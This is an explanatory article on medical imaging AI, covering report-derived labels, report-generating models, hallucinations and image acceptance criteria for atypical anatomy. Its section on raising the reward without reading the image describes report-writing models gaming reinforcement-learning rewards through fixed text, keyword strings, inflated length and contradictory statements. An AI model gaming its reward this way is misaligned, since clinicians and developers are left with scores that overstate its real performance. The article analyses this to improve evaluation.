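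*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) labeled 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital from their written reports. A program reads each report and fills in labels for 14 observations, such as pneumonia, fractures, and tubes or other devices.

### From a sentence to a label

The CheXpert labeller is a set of hand-written rules. Newer methods have overtaken it, but they face the same decisions. It works on the "impression", the part of a report that summarises the key findings, in three steps:

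1. Find every mention of an observation, using a long list of phrases that radiologists compiled.
2. Classify each mention as uncertain, negative or positive. A mention that matches none of the rules for uncertainty or negation counts as positive.
3. Combine the mentions. One positive mention makes the observation positive. Failing that, one uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and failing that, a negative mention makes it negative. An observation that never comes up stays blank.

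One report from the collection gives these results:

| Wording | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "diffuse reticular pattern" | Lung opacity | positive |
| "can be seen with an atypical infection" | Pneumonia | uncertain |
| "no focal consolidation" | Consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material) | negative |
| "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax | negative |
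| "old right rib fractures" | Fracture | positive |

The outline of the heart and middle of the chest also gets a negative label. The other seven observations stay blank, including cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung).

The labeller checks for "cannot exclude" and similar expressions of doubt before it checks for negation. Otherwise, it would match the word "exclude" in "cannot exclude pneumothorax" and record that there was no pneumothorax.

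Irvin and colleagues checked the labeller on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. They used the *F1 score*, which counts correct detections against both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Averaged over the observations, F1 was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for negation and 0.77 for uncertainty.

### What to do with "uncertain" and "not mentioned"

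A network that learns yes/no answers cannot use the label "uncertain" as it stands. Developers can drop these cases or count them all as present or all as absent, and the choice changes the training set a great deal:

| Observation | Positive | Uncertain | Positive if "uncertain" counts as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 75,696 | 9,419 | 85,115 |
| Atelectasis | 29,333 | 29,377 | 58,710 |
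| Consolidation | 12,730 | 23,976 | 36,706 |
| Pneumonia | 4,576 | 15,658 | 20,234 |

Counting "uncertain" as present more than quadruples the number of pneumonia cases. Irvin and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the labels and tested them on 200 examinations that three radiologists had labelled from the images. For atelectasis, counting "uncertain" as present gave an AUC of 0.858, and counting it as absent gave 0.811. For consolidation, counting it as absent gave the higher AUC, 0.932 compared with 0.899, although that difference could be due to chance.

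This is probably because Stanford's radiologists often wrote that a shadow might be "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both uncertain, and the panel often decided that such cases were atelectasis. The best rule therefore depends on what a hospital's radiologists mean when they hedge, and it may not suit another hospital's reports.

Blanks get less attention. In the published counts for CheXpert, the positive, uncertain and negative labels add up to 100% of the training examinations, so the negatives must include the blanks. The patient in the sample report therefore counts as having no cardiomegaly, although the radiologist never mentioned it. Counting blanks as negative is still common. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), for example, does this and counts uncertain findings as positive.

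### Language models as labellers

Labelling rules fail on wording their authors did not foresee. *PromptRad* (2026) notes that the abbreviation "R/O", for "rule out", can mislead NegBio, an older rule-based labeller. *CheXbert* (2020) replaced the rules with BERT, an early language model, trained on an existing labeller's output and expert annotations.

Larger language models now do much of this work, though the measured gain is sometimes small. Abdullah and Kim (2025), in *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, trained a small language model and tested it on 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, another large chest X-ray collection. Its average F1 was 0.901, compared with 0.905 for CheXbert and 0.886 for the CheXpert rules. *CLEAR* (2025) reports a larger gain, with a language-model labeller that was 15.8% more accurate than the best earlier labeller at identifying findings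 that were present.

Language models also make it easier to label additional findings. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) used a large model to label reports for 76 kinds of abnormality, compared with 13 for an earlier labeller of this type, and then trained a smaller model on those labels.

Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to recheck the labels of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans. On 100 reports that radiologists had labelled by hand, the average F1 was 93.8% for the original labels, 95.1% for GPT-5.4, and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models. Across the whole collection, GPT-5.4's labels differed from the original ones in 3.6% of cases, or nearly 16,000 labels.

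Agreement between the old and new labels was lowest for lymphadenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes), with a kappa of only 0.31. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements in which only one label fitted the report, and chose GPT-5.4's label in 91. In some of the disputed reports, the radiologist had merely mentioned lymph nodes a few millimetres across, which were recorded as disease in the old labels.

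All of these scores compare a label with the text of the report, so a labeller could score 100% and still give the wrong label for the image.

### What the radiologist left out

A radiologist writes for the doctor who requested the image. In intensive care, that doctor may only want to know whether a tube is in the right place, so the radiologist may not mention an enlarged heart that the ward staff already know about. Reporting habits also differ. *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026) distinguishes exhaustive reports, which list every normal and abnormal finding, from minimal ones, which list only the abnormalities that matter for treatment.

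Findings omitted from reports can harm labels more than extraction errors do. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019), two groups of radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-ray examinations. When judging whether anything was abnormal, the automatic labels matched the reports with an F1 of 83%, but the reports matched the images with an F1 of only 69%, which better extraction could not improve.

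Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, asked two radiologists to look again at X-rays from CheXpert:

| Finding | Share of cases with the finding that the report did not mention | Share of unmentioned cases that had the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 16 of 142 (11%) | 16 of 81 (20%) |
| Atelectasis | 21 of 55 (38%) | 21 of 213 (10%) |
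| Cardiomegaly | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

For cardiomegaly, counting a blank as "absent" would be right 93% of the time but would label 44% of the enlarged hearts as normal. These percentages come from a small number of cases and a generous definition, which counted a finding as present if either radiologist thought it at least probable. If radiologists leave out a disease more often in some groups of patients, a model trained on their reports can learn to overlook it in those groups too.

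Sometimes the radiologist does mention the finding but uses a different threshold for it than the experts who label the images. *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (Kooklan, 2026) compared a language model's reading of knee MRI reports with expert labels for the images, but only 58 examinations had both.

| Finding, in knees where the experts saw it | Report: present | Report: absent | Not mentioned |
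|---|---|---|---|
| Torn anterior cruciate ligament | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| Fluid in the joint | 18 | 13 | 4 |
| Synovitis (inflamed joint lining) | 11 | 2 | 14 |

Radiologists almost always reported a torn ligament but often left out synovitis. When the experts saw joint fluid and the report didn't match, the fluid was more often recorded as "absent" than left out. This is probably because the experts counted smaller amounts, although an extraction error would look the same in this table.

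One way to handle findings that a report doesn't mention is to leave them out of the loss function, as Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) do in *Super-Generalist* when training a CT model to locate lesions. But radiologists seldom record the absence of minor findings. Of the 31 knees in which Kooklan's experts saw no synovitis, only one had a report that ruled it out, so leaving out unmentioned findings would leave hardly any negative examples. *EviDent-CBCT* (2026) includes a compromise for dental scans that counts an unmentioned finding as negative but gives it less weight.

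Kobayashi and colleagues correct for the missing cases statistically. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show an enlarged heart and the reports mention 60 of them. If α is the true share of patients with the finding, here 0.1, the corrected loss is

loss = α × (loss on mentioned cases, labelled "present") + (loss on all cases, labelled "absent") − α × (loss on mentioned cases, labelled "absent")

The middle term wrongly counts all 100 enlarged hearts as normal. The last term subtracts their estimated contribution, using the 60 mentioned cases to represent all 100. When an experiment randomly deleted up to 30% of the positive mentions, the model's sensitivity stayed at about 0.76, while the sensitivity of a model without the correction fell.

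However, radiologists do not omit findings at random. The enlarged hearts they left out looked measurably different from those they mentioned, and the correction recovered no more of the omitted enlarged hearts than ordinary training did. Anyone using the correction must also estimate α, which is hard from reports that leave the finding out.

Better labels don't guarantee a better model, either. Kooklan averaged the report labels with an image model's predictions, which raised the labels' AUC against the experts from 0.892 to 0.927. But a network trained on the averaged labels scored 0.872 on the competition's hidden test, slightly lower than the 0.877 scored by one trained on the report labels alone.

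### Models that write reports

Some newer systems skip the labels and learn to write the report itself. In the first stage of training, the model sees an image and learns to predict the radiologist's report one word at a time. The loss is cross-entropy again, added up over the words:

loss = −Σ ln p(next word | image, words so far)

This training teaches a model to write fluent reports, but it gives every word equal weight. After "no pleural", the next word is nearly always "effusion", whatever the image shows, so a model can predict many words correctly by learning how radiologists write. A model that confuses "left" with "right" gets only one word wrong, but that error could send a surgeon to the wrong lung.

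Developers therefore often add *reinforcement learning*, in which a program gives each finished draft a score, called the reward. In GRPO, a popular method, the model writes several drafts for the same image, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a model for CT scans with this reward:

R = 2.0 × r_set + 0.5 × r_struct + r_len

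The first term is twice the F1 score between the abnormalities in the draft's final answer and those in the reference. If the reference lists an effusion, atelectasis and a nodule, and the draft lists an effusion, a nodule, emphysema and a fracture, two findings match. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or 0.57, so the draft earns 1.14 of a possible 2 points. An answer that combines "no finding" with an abnormality gets zero for this term. The second term awards at most half a point for the right headings and layout, and the third penalises unsuitable lengths.

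In an outside test of this model and others, *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to match the findings in each draft with those in the radiologist's report and count the clinically significant errors. The study compared each model with a fixed text that gave the same description of a normal scan for every patient. On CT-RATE, NV-Reason-CT made 1.67 significant errors per report, compared with 2.11 for the fixed text.

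That improvement is real but rare. In 38 of 41 tests on four collections, CT models did significantly worse than the fixed text. The fixed text misses every abnormality but adds no false ones, whereas the CT models added between 0.4 and 3.2 unsupported significant findings per report. One model, Merlin, reported that the uterus had been removed in 86% of the patients whose reference report described a prostate. Chest X-ray models did better. The best made 2.08 significant errors per report on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 2.53 for the fixed text.

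Some of the "unsupported" findings may be real ones that the radiologist left out. Corbière and colleagues calculated that, on two of the collections, 43% to 69% of the unsupported findings would have to be excusable for the model to match the fixed text, even in the most favourable case. Radiologists often omit findings, but probably not that often when the findings are this important.

On one collection, radiologists had given 1,852 measurements for findings that the NV-Reason-CT model also reported, but the model stated only 13 of them. This may be partly because its reward has no term for measurements.

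Reinforcement learning seems to help overall. *Astra* (2026), a paper on another CT model, reports better clinical scores on its own data and on six outside collections after GRPO, but the results depended strongly on the reward design.

### How often models invent findings

A plausible statement that the image does not support is often called a *hallucination*. Alshahrani and Behzad (2026), in *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI*, review the evidence across several kinds of imaging, but several of their headline figures do not mean what they appear to mean:

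- **76.6% versus 51.3%.** These are the shares of answers without hallucinations from general and medical models. Alshahrani and Behzad credit them to a 2025 preprint by Kim and colleagues and acknowledge that the benchmark leans towards language tasks. They give the p-value as 0.012 in one place and below 0.001 in another.
- **86.4%.** The abstract presents this as a reduction in hallucinations when a model reasons step by step. In the body of the review, it is the share of comparisons in which such reasoning helped at all.
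- **99.1%.** This is supposedly the share of AI flags that needed human correction. It comes from a study by Topff and colleagues (2024), in which software looked for findings that radiologists might have missed. Experts confirmed 47 of 5,289 flagged cases as clinically relevant. The study did not test written reports for invented findings.

The review also says that a radiologist's check reduced false positives by 83.7% in one passage and by 18% in another. The ranges it quotes, 5.8–27.6% before the check and 2.4–12.6% after, imply a reduction of about 55%. The error counts from Corbière and colleagues are better evidence on report-writing models, because they come from comparing drafts with radiologists' reports for the same scans.

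### Raising the reward without reading the image better

A model can earn part of almost any reward by learning what reports usually contain. If 40% of the scans in a collection were normal, a model that always answered "no finding" would average 0.8 of the 2 points that the NV-Reason-CT formula gives for correct findings.

Some rewards are even easier to earn. For chest X-rays, *DobicVLM* (2026) gives 0.30 for the right headings, 0.30 for naming every structure on an anatomical checklist, 0.05 for a suitable length and 0.35 for overlap with the wording of the radiologist's impression. A model could earn 0.65 out of 1 by writing the same text for every patient, and more if that text resembled the usual impression.

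Measures of medical content are vulnerable too. RadGraph F1 compares the medical terms and their relations in a draft with those in the reference. According to *REVA-PO* (2026), a string of frequent medical keywords can score higher than a more useful report. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training on RadGraph F1 produced very short reports and improved no other score. In one project that Corbière and colleagues cite, training with GREEN, which uses a language model as the judge, made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

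Developers penalise extreme lengths and contradictions, and they combine measures so that exploiting one of them is not enough to earn a high reward. RadCliQ, a composite reward, gave the best results on four of seven measures in the comparison that exposed the short reports. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) points to newer rewards that score individual findings, because one score for a whole report gives the model little information about which finding it got wrong.

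Developers can also rescore the drafts with a judge that took no part in training, since scores can depend heavily on the judge. In *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*, Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray, while a second model judged whether the checklist supported a sentence from a report. If the checklist left out effusion, the judge had to classify "no pleural effusion" as supported or not. The eight judges tested accepted between 1% and 97% of such negative statements when they were correct.

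When the researchers entered every unmentioned finding as "absent", the measured benefit of training rose from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points with the judge used in training, but fell from 7.0 to 3.1 with an independent judge. The same trained models produced the checklists in both cases, so part of the apparent improvement depended on how the judge treated blanks.

### A network that memorised 497 cases

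*Clinical Reasoning Under a Partially Observed Objective* (George, Arun and colleagues, September 2026) tested what a model had learned from reports. The team was competing to write reports for cone beam CT, a three-dimensional X-ray scan of the jaws, using 622 cases from four centres. Factual agreement with the reference report made up 80% of the final score and similarity of wording 20%, but competitors could see only the wording score while they worked.

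The team first trained a network with 29 million parameters to predict which of about 1,000 standard statements belonged in each report. On cases outside the training data its AUC was 0.486, no better than guessing, even though the training loss had fallen steadily and a common measure of accuracy had risen slowly. The network had memorised its 497 training cases and learned nothing that applied to other patients. Simple linear models, one for each statement, reached an AUC of 0.593 using 122 numbers that summarise the scan.

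The smaller model was better, but still not useful:

| System | Estimated final score |
|---|---|
| Network with 29 million adjustable numbers | 0.340 |
| Linear model | 0.354 |
| How common each statement is, without the image | 0.358 |
| One fixed report for every patient | 0.400 |
| Fixed report, adjusted using the scan's dimensions | 0.412 |

The scores are estimates, because the official tool for judging factual agreement was unavailable and the team wrote a substitute. By these estimates, neither model that used the image content did better than a method that ignored it.

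One reason is that much of the wording had little to do with the patient. The scanning centre alone predicted the choice of sentence with an AUC of 0.718, compared with 0.663 for a model that used the image. The network was therefore being trained partly to reproduce each centre's house style, which cannot be seen in a patient's jaw. There were only 497 training cases, so the result does not show that a large network would fail with many more.

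The scoring also rewarded contradictions, because incompatible statements each earn credit in the cases where they are true. When it only maximised the score, the selection program wrote a report that described the same two wisdom teeth as missing, partly impacted and fully erupted. The team added rules to block such combinations.

George and colleagues' final system reads only the scan's dimensions and spacing from the file header, which show what parts of the jaw the scan covers but not whether disease is present. It came third in the competition's automatic ranking on 50 cases from a new centre. They warn that a disease's absence from the system's report is not evidence that the patient doesn't have it.

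## Patients whose anatomy cannot meet the acceptance criteria

An image must meet acceptance criteria before the system can read it, and experts write these criteria with typical anatomy in mind. If a criterion requires a structure that the patient doesn't have, even a skilled probe operator can't produce an acceptable image. The software may reject every attempt, repeatedly prompt for a better image, or accept a wrong view that resembles the expected one.

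### A missing structure in the fetal brain

The clearest example is the cavum septum pellucidum, the small fluid-filled space that Sonio Detect looks for in images of the fetal brain. The International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG, 2020) says the cavum should always be visible on ultrasound from about 17 to 20 weeks of pregnancy until 37 weeks. If it isn't visible, the fetus may lack a corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. ISUOG considers the absence of the membranes on either side of the cavum highly suspicious for several severe malformations, including holoprosencephaly, in which the front of the brain fails to divide in two.

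ISUOG notes that a completely normal fetus occasionally has no fluid in the cavum. The review *Non-visualisation of cavum septi pellucidi* (Hosseinzadeh, Luo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study that found the cavum in every normal fetus between 18 and 37 weeks, but in only 79% between 38 and 41 weeks. In mid-pregnancy, though, a fetus whose cavum cannot be found usually has other brain abnormalities.

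"The cavum is visible" is therefore both an acceptance criterion, as in Sonio Detect, and an interpretation rule, as in Sonio Suspect. Other items on the FDA's list for Sonio Detect can also serve as both, such as the requirements that the kidney view show two kidneys and the abdominal view show a stomach. If a fetus has only one kidney, the software's yellow mark is correct, but it presents the missing kidney as a fault in the image, so the natural response is to scan again.

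Scanning again is usually the right response, as a rough calculation shows. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues put the frequency of a missing corpus callosum at 0.5 to 7 per 10,000 live births. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 fetuses have no cavum, and that the software overlooks a visible cavum in 6.6% of images, version 2's average miss rate for brain structures. Given one image from each of 10,000 fetuses, the software would mark the cavum as missing wrongly in about 660 images and correctly in 5, so a sonographer who attributed the mark to a software error or the angle of the slice would be right more than 99% of the time.

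Suppose she takes three images and the cavum fails in all of them. If the software's misses were independent, only about 3 of the normal fetuses would fail three times (0.066³ × 10,000), along with 4 or 5 of the fetuses that have no cavum. A malformation would then be more likely than not. Real misses aren't independent, because an awkward fetal position can spoil every image, so three failures are weaker evidence of a malformation than this calculation implies. They are still evidence, but a checklist that scores each image separately doesn't combine the three results.

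The software could also make the opposite mistake and detect a cavum that isn't there. The columns of the fornix, a pair of nerve bundles just below the cavum, can look very much like it on ultrasound. Fetal Medicine Barcelona's *Fetal Neurosonography Clinical Guide* (2023) recommends that sonographers identify the columns, which appear as three parallel lines in a slightly lower slice, so that they don't overlook a missing cavum. If Sonio's detector mistakes the columns for the cavum, the image passes both criteria that mention the cavum.

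A detector that checks only whether the cavum is present can also miss one with the wrong shape. When only part of the corpus callosum is missing, the cavum is usually present but may be too short. *Anomalies on anterior and posterior complex views in fetuses with partial agenesis* describes 22 such fetuses, and the cavum looked abnormal in 20 of them. The detector could correctly report a cavum in many of these images, and the sonographer could move on without noticing the abnormality.

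Scores have the same ambiguity as checklists. *AI supported fetal echocardiography with quality assessment* (Taksoee-Vester, Mikolaj and colleagues, 2024) describes a Danish system that scores images of the fetal heart from 1 to 10. An image gets 10 if the outline of the structure is perfect, 5 if there is some shadow or blur, and 1 if nobody can see the outline. A missing structure has no outline, so by this definition it would also score 1, the same as one hidden behind a rib. The system also saves the highest-scoring images, which would tend to favour those in which the heart looks complete.

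It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Neither the FDA's summary of Sonio Detect nor the later abstract by Morisset, Amabile and colleagues lists fetuses with malformations among the groups that the company checked separately. Version 2's high specificity for brain structures doesn't answer the question either. In ordinary test images, a structure is usually absent because the slice passes above or below it, and recognising this is a different task from noticing that a cavum is missing from a slice where it belongs.

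### Abnormal hearts in fetal screening

Heart defects have received more study. Many systems work in two stages: one network selects the standard views, and a second checks them for disease. Azzam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound*, warn that the first network, usually trained on normal hearts, may discard the frames that show a defect, so the second never receives them. *Evolving the Era of 5D Ultrasound*, a systematic review, also lists the lack of training on abnormal cases among the limitations developers report.

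Azzam and colleagues trained their frame selector on both normal and diseased hearts. They report that this improved its recognition of heart views in fetuses with defects without worsening it in normal ones. Their complete system found 97.2% of the defects in 177 test examinations, with a specificity of 99.0%. These figures are probably too high, because two thirds of the healthy fetuses in the whole dataset came from public collections, which supplied only one of the fetuses with a defect. The system could therefore have scored well partly by recognizing which collection an examination came from. Including diseased hearts in the frame selector's training is still a sensible remedy.

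The best evidence on whether such tools fail on abnormal hearts comes from a London trial reported by Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*. The trial included 78 pregnant women, 26 of whom were carrying a fetus with a known heart defect. Each woman had two scans by different sonographers, one with the software and one without. The software recognised 13 standard views, saved images of them and took four measurements, but left the diagnosis to the sonographer. Its developers had trained it on 7,309 videos of routine scans, in which most hearts would have been normal.

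| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Heart defects detected | 21 of 26 (80.8%) | 20 of 26 (76.9%) |
| Healthy hearts correctly cleared | 52 of 52 (100%) | 48 of 52 (92.3%) |
| Median scanning time | 11.4 minutes | 19.7 minutes |

The first row looks no worse with the software than without it, which is evidence against the idea that abnormal hearts regularly make the software fail in ways that mislead sonographers. (The abstract's higher figures, 88.9% and 81.5%, count all malformations, including those outside the heart.) But with only 26 affected fetuses, the true difference in sensitivity could be anywhere from 19 percentage points worse with the software to 27 points better.

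The trial counted a scan as positive if the sonographer described at least one heart view as abnormal or not seen and referred the woman to a specialist. So if the software could not capture a view because the heart was malformed, and the sonographer referred the woman for that reason, the trial counted a success. A good sonographer should make that referral, but it means the results measure the combined performance of the sonographer and the software.

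In *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*, Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) examined more directly what the software had captured. They used scans of 48 fetuses from the trial, 24 of them with heart defects. For each of five heart views, they selected the nine frames with the highest quality scores and cut a five-second clip around each, merging any that overlapped. Every fetus had at least one clip for every view, but the still images that sonographers saved manually included the four-chamber view for 47 of the 48 fetuses and the view of the three vessels and windpipe for only 41.

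This result is at odds with the simple claim that view-finding software fails on abnormal hearts, but one clip per view is an easy standard to meet. The count of 48 out of 48 includes any clip with the right label, whether or not it showed the right anatomy. An 11.4-minute scan at 25 frames a second contains about 17,000 frames. If the software wrongly labelled one frame in 1,000 as a four-chamber view, it would have 17 candidates, enough to fill the nine places without a single correct view.

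The experts' verdicts on the clips are more informative. Five specialists in the fetal heart reviewed the clips and the still images, and for each fetus they could answer "normal", "abnormal" or "uncertain, images insufficient for decision". Day and colleagues report the results with "uncertain" counted first as abnormal and then as normal, and the difference between the two gives the share of uncertain answers:

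| Share of expert readings that were "uncertain" | Fetuses with heart defects | Fetuses with normal hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Video clips selected by software | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Still images saved by sonographers | 30.8% | 40.0% |

The experts found the clips insufficient less often for abnormal hearts than for normal ones. They also called 85.8% of the abnormal hearts abnormal outright from the clips, compared with 64.2% from the stills. An expert who saw an obvious defect in one view had no reason to report a problem with the other four, so some clips may still have shown the wrong thing, but as a set they usually contained what an expert needed. The five-second window may partly explain this, because a badly chosen frame can have a useful one just before or after it.

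Neither study provides much evidence about the most distorted hearts. Eight of the 24 fetuses had a right aortic arch, in which the body's main artery passes on the wrong side of the windpipe but the four chambers usually look normal. Only one had hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left ventricle is tiny. A perfect result in 24 fetuses is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. The trial recruited only fetuses whose defects doctors had already found, so hearts that are hard to recognise as abnormal may be under-represented. It also excluded fetuses with known genetic abnormalities or malformations elsewhere in the body, so it provides no answer to the question about the cavum. All the scans used one model of ultrasound machine, and several of the researchers own shares in a company that aims to sell the software.

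### Heart measurements that the software withholds

Software for adults can also fail to produce a result after the scan is finished. In the nurse trial of Caption Guidance, the company ran the scans through a separate program, AutoEF, which estimates the *ejection fraction*, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that the heart pumps out with each beat. AutoEF gave no estimate unless it had good clips of two views. According to the FDA decision reproduced by Innolitics, it returned a result for 65.5% of the nurses' examinations and 85.1% of the sonographers' examinations of the same patients.

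About 15% of patients got no result even when a trained sonographer held the probe, either because of their anatomy or because of the program's limits. When nurses scanned with guidance, roughly another 20% got no result. The program's standard doesn't seem unreasonable, since the cardiologists judged that 70.4% of the nurses' examinations contained both views at diagnostic quality.

When AutoEF returned a result for both scans, the results differed by an average of 3.96 percentage points, which is good agreement. But this average excludes at least the 34.5% of patients whose nurse scan gave no result, and they are unlikely to be a random sample. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* (Shittu and Quaye, 2025) lists obesity, chronic lung disease and mechanical ventilation as conditions that make the heart hard to image. A patient on a ventilator may well need the measurement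 more urgently than a clinic outpatient.

Withholding the ejection fraction was still the right choice, since a wrong value could lead to the wrong treatment. It did little harm in the trial because almost all of the nurses' examinations were good enough for a cardiologist to judge the left ventricle's function by eye. Nearly all of the patients without a number could therefore still have had a rough assessment.

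The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Caption Interpretation Automated Ejection Fraction Software* describes a later version that can work from several combinations of three views, or from a single view taken at the tip of the heart. On 186 examinations of adults, its typical error was 7.3 percentage points with the two views that the old version needed, 7.8 with the four-chamber view alone and 8.3 with the two-chamber view alone. Accepting a patient who has only one good view therefore adds at most about one percentage point to the typical error. The program also displays an expected error based on image quality, such as "±6%", and alerts the user if no clip is good enough. A doctor who only needs to know whether the heart is pumping very badly will often find an approximate number with a stated margin of error more useful than no number.

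### Retinal photographs that cannot be graded

Retinal screening has long had this problem because the camera needs a clear path through the eye, which a cataract, or clouding of the lens, blocks. In a British study of 3,650 people with diabetes (Scanlon et al., 2005), about 20% had ungradable photographs without pupil-widening drops and about 4% with them. Age was the strongest predictor of an ungradable photograph. More than half of the photographs that remained ungradable after the drops came from eyes with an obvious cataract. Diabetes makes cataracts more likely, so a rule that rejects cloudy photographs will tend to reject people who have had diabetes for a long time, who are also at higher risk of retinopathy.

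The best-known account of rejection in practice is a 2020 report by Beede and colleagues at Google on the company's retinopathy system, which rejected about 21% of 1,838 photographs in 11 clinics in Thailand. Poor lighting was a major cause, as few clinics had a room that the nurses could darken. A patient with a rejected photograph was supposed to see a specialist even if the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye, and this could mean a long journey on another day.

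The more recent check of Google's system in India suggests that the software still rejects photographs strictly. It rejected 20.9% of them, while the ophthalmologists rejected only 13.1%, so more than a third of the photographs it rejected were good enough for the ophthalmologists. The harm to these patients was an unnecessary appointment rather than a missed disease.

### The arithmetic of selective rejection

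Rejecting images does the most harm when it mainly affects the patients who are most likely to be ill. Suppose 1,000 people come for screening. Of the 900 with typical anatomy, 2% have the disease, and the software rejects 5% of the group's images. Of the 100 with atypical anatomy, 10% have the disease, and the software rejects 40% of the group's images. Within each group, it rejects images of diseased and healthy people at the same rate. The model has a sensitivity of 95% on the images the software accepts.

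| | Typical | Atypical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the disease | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Of these, accepted | 17.1 | 6.0 | 23.1 |
| Of these, found by the model | 16.2 | 5.7 | 21.9 |
| Share of all cases found | 90% | 57% | 78% |

In general,

share of all cases found = sensitivity on accepted images × share of diseased patients whose images are accepted

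which here is 0.95 × (23.1 / 28), or 78%. Of the six or so missed cases, the model misreads only about one. The other five never reach it.

A test on accepted images cannot reveal this. It divides the 21.9 cases found by the 23.1 accepted and reports 95%, leaving the 4.9 rejected cases out of both numbers. Reporting the overall rejection rate as well doesn't help much, because it is only 8.5% (85 of the 1,000 patients) even though the software rejects 40% of the atypical group. Even separate rejection rates for the two groups may not be enough if the disease itself causes the rejection, as a missing cavum would. If the 40 rejected atypical patients included all ten who had the disease, the model would find only 16.2 of the 28 cases, or 58%, but the rejection rates and the 95% would stay the same.

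The Danish heart study shows how much the choice of images can raise a model's measured accuracy. Taksoee-Vester and colleagues reported that the model identified the required structures with an average accuracy of 0.91 across the whole test set and 0.97 on images with above-average quality scores. For the view of the three vessels and windpipe, accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.92. A screening study can also count every diseased person who came for the examination and treat a rejected image as a missed case unless someone followed it up.

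### When a rejection is the safe outcome

In the example, rejected patients are more than twice as likely to have the disease as accepted ones (5.8% compared with 2.5%), so they are well worth a doctor's time. If a doctor examines all 85 rejected patients and recognises 90% of the disease among them, the share of all cases found rises from 78% to 94%, almost as high as if the software had accepted everyone. If only half of the rejected patients attend, the share is 86%. The safety of a strict acceptance criterion therefore depends on how many of the patients it excludes then see someone who can make the diagnosis.

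The effect of a rejection also depends on how the operator interprets it. "Retake the image" is no longer good advice after five failures. If the cavum stays invisible, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues recommend MRI to confirm the finding and look for other abnormalities. In one study they cite, MRI detected abnormal membranes around the cavum in all 23 affected fetuses, while ultrasound detected them in only 16. A quality checker could count failed attempts and suggest a referral after a set number. The count would have to exclude pregnancies before about 18 weeks or after about 37, when a missing cavum can be normal.

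An experienced sonographer may do this without prompting, but a novice has good reason to assume that she is at fault. The FDA's decision on Caption Guidance lists delay, prolonged examination and unnecessary additional procedures as the risks when the software fails to guide the user to a good image. It doesn't list the risk that the software guides the user to a convincing image of the wrong thing, though it warns that a qualified professional must check the images for anatomical correctness.

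### Children, implants and earlier surgery

Children are the largest group whose anatomy differs from that of the adults in most training data. The FDA authorised Caption Guidance for adults only and, according to its decision, the company used no existing clinical data to support use in children. AutoEF is also limited to adults. A hospital using these products on children would therefore have no evidence from the authorisation about how often the guidance was right, though this doesn't show that either product would fail on a child.

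One of the nine prospective studies that Shittu and Quaye reviewed involved children. Health workers without specialist training used AI guidance to scan 50 children in Uganda for rheumatic heart disease, which damages the heart's valves after an infection. Their scans were good enough to assess the mitral valve in more than 90% of cases, but leakage of the aortic valve in only about 79% and narrowing of that valve in 50%. Shittu and Quaye attribute the weaker results to measurements of blood flow, which require careful alignment of the ultrasound beam, and suggest that a child's small chest may even make the heart easier to image. But rheumatic disease generally leaves the chambers and vessels in their usual places, so the study is little guide to children born with a heart defect, whose anatomy may not match the standard views at all.

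Earlier surgery can move organs or leave metal behind. The HeartFocus trial, for example, excluded patients whose heart had shifted after the removal of a lung. *AI struggles with external spinal implant scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study of software that measures the angles between bones on X-rays of the lower back. The software rejected many X-rays of patients with implants because screws and rods hide the outlines it needs. The researchers added a network that erases the metal and replaces it with a prediction of the bone underneath.

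| | Original hospital | Outside hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected X-rays, before and after adding the network | 95 → 34 | 110 → 38 |
| Average error in the angle between the two lowest vertebrae measured | about 16° → 4.7° | about 14° → about 9.6° |

The new network reduced rejections by about 65% in both places. But at the outside hospital the remaining error was twice as large, and the improvement in accuracy was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yesil considers an error of nearly 10 degrees too large for surgeons who are checking a fusion or planning another operation.

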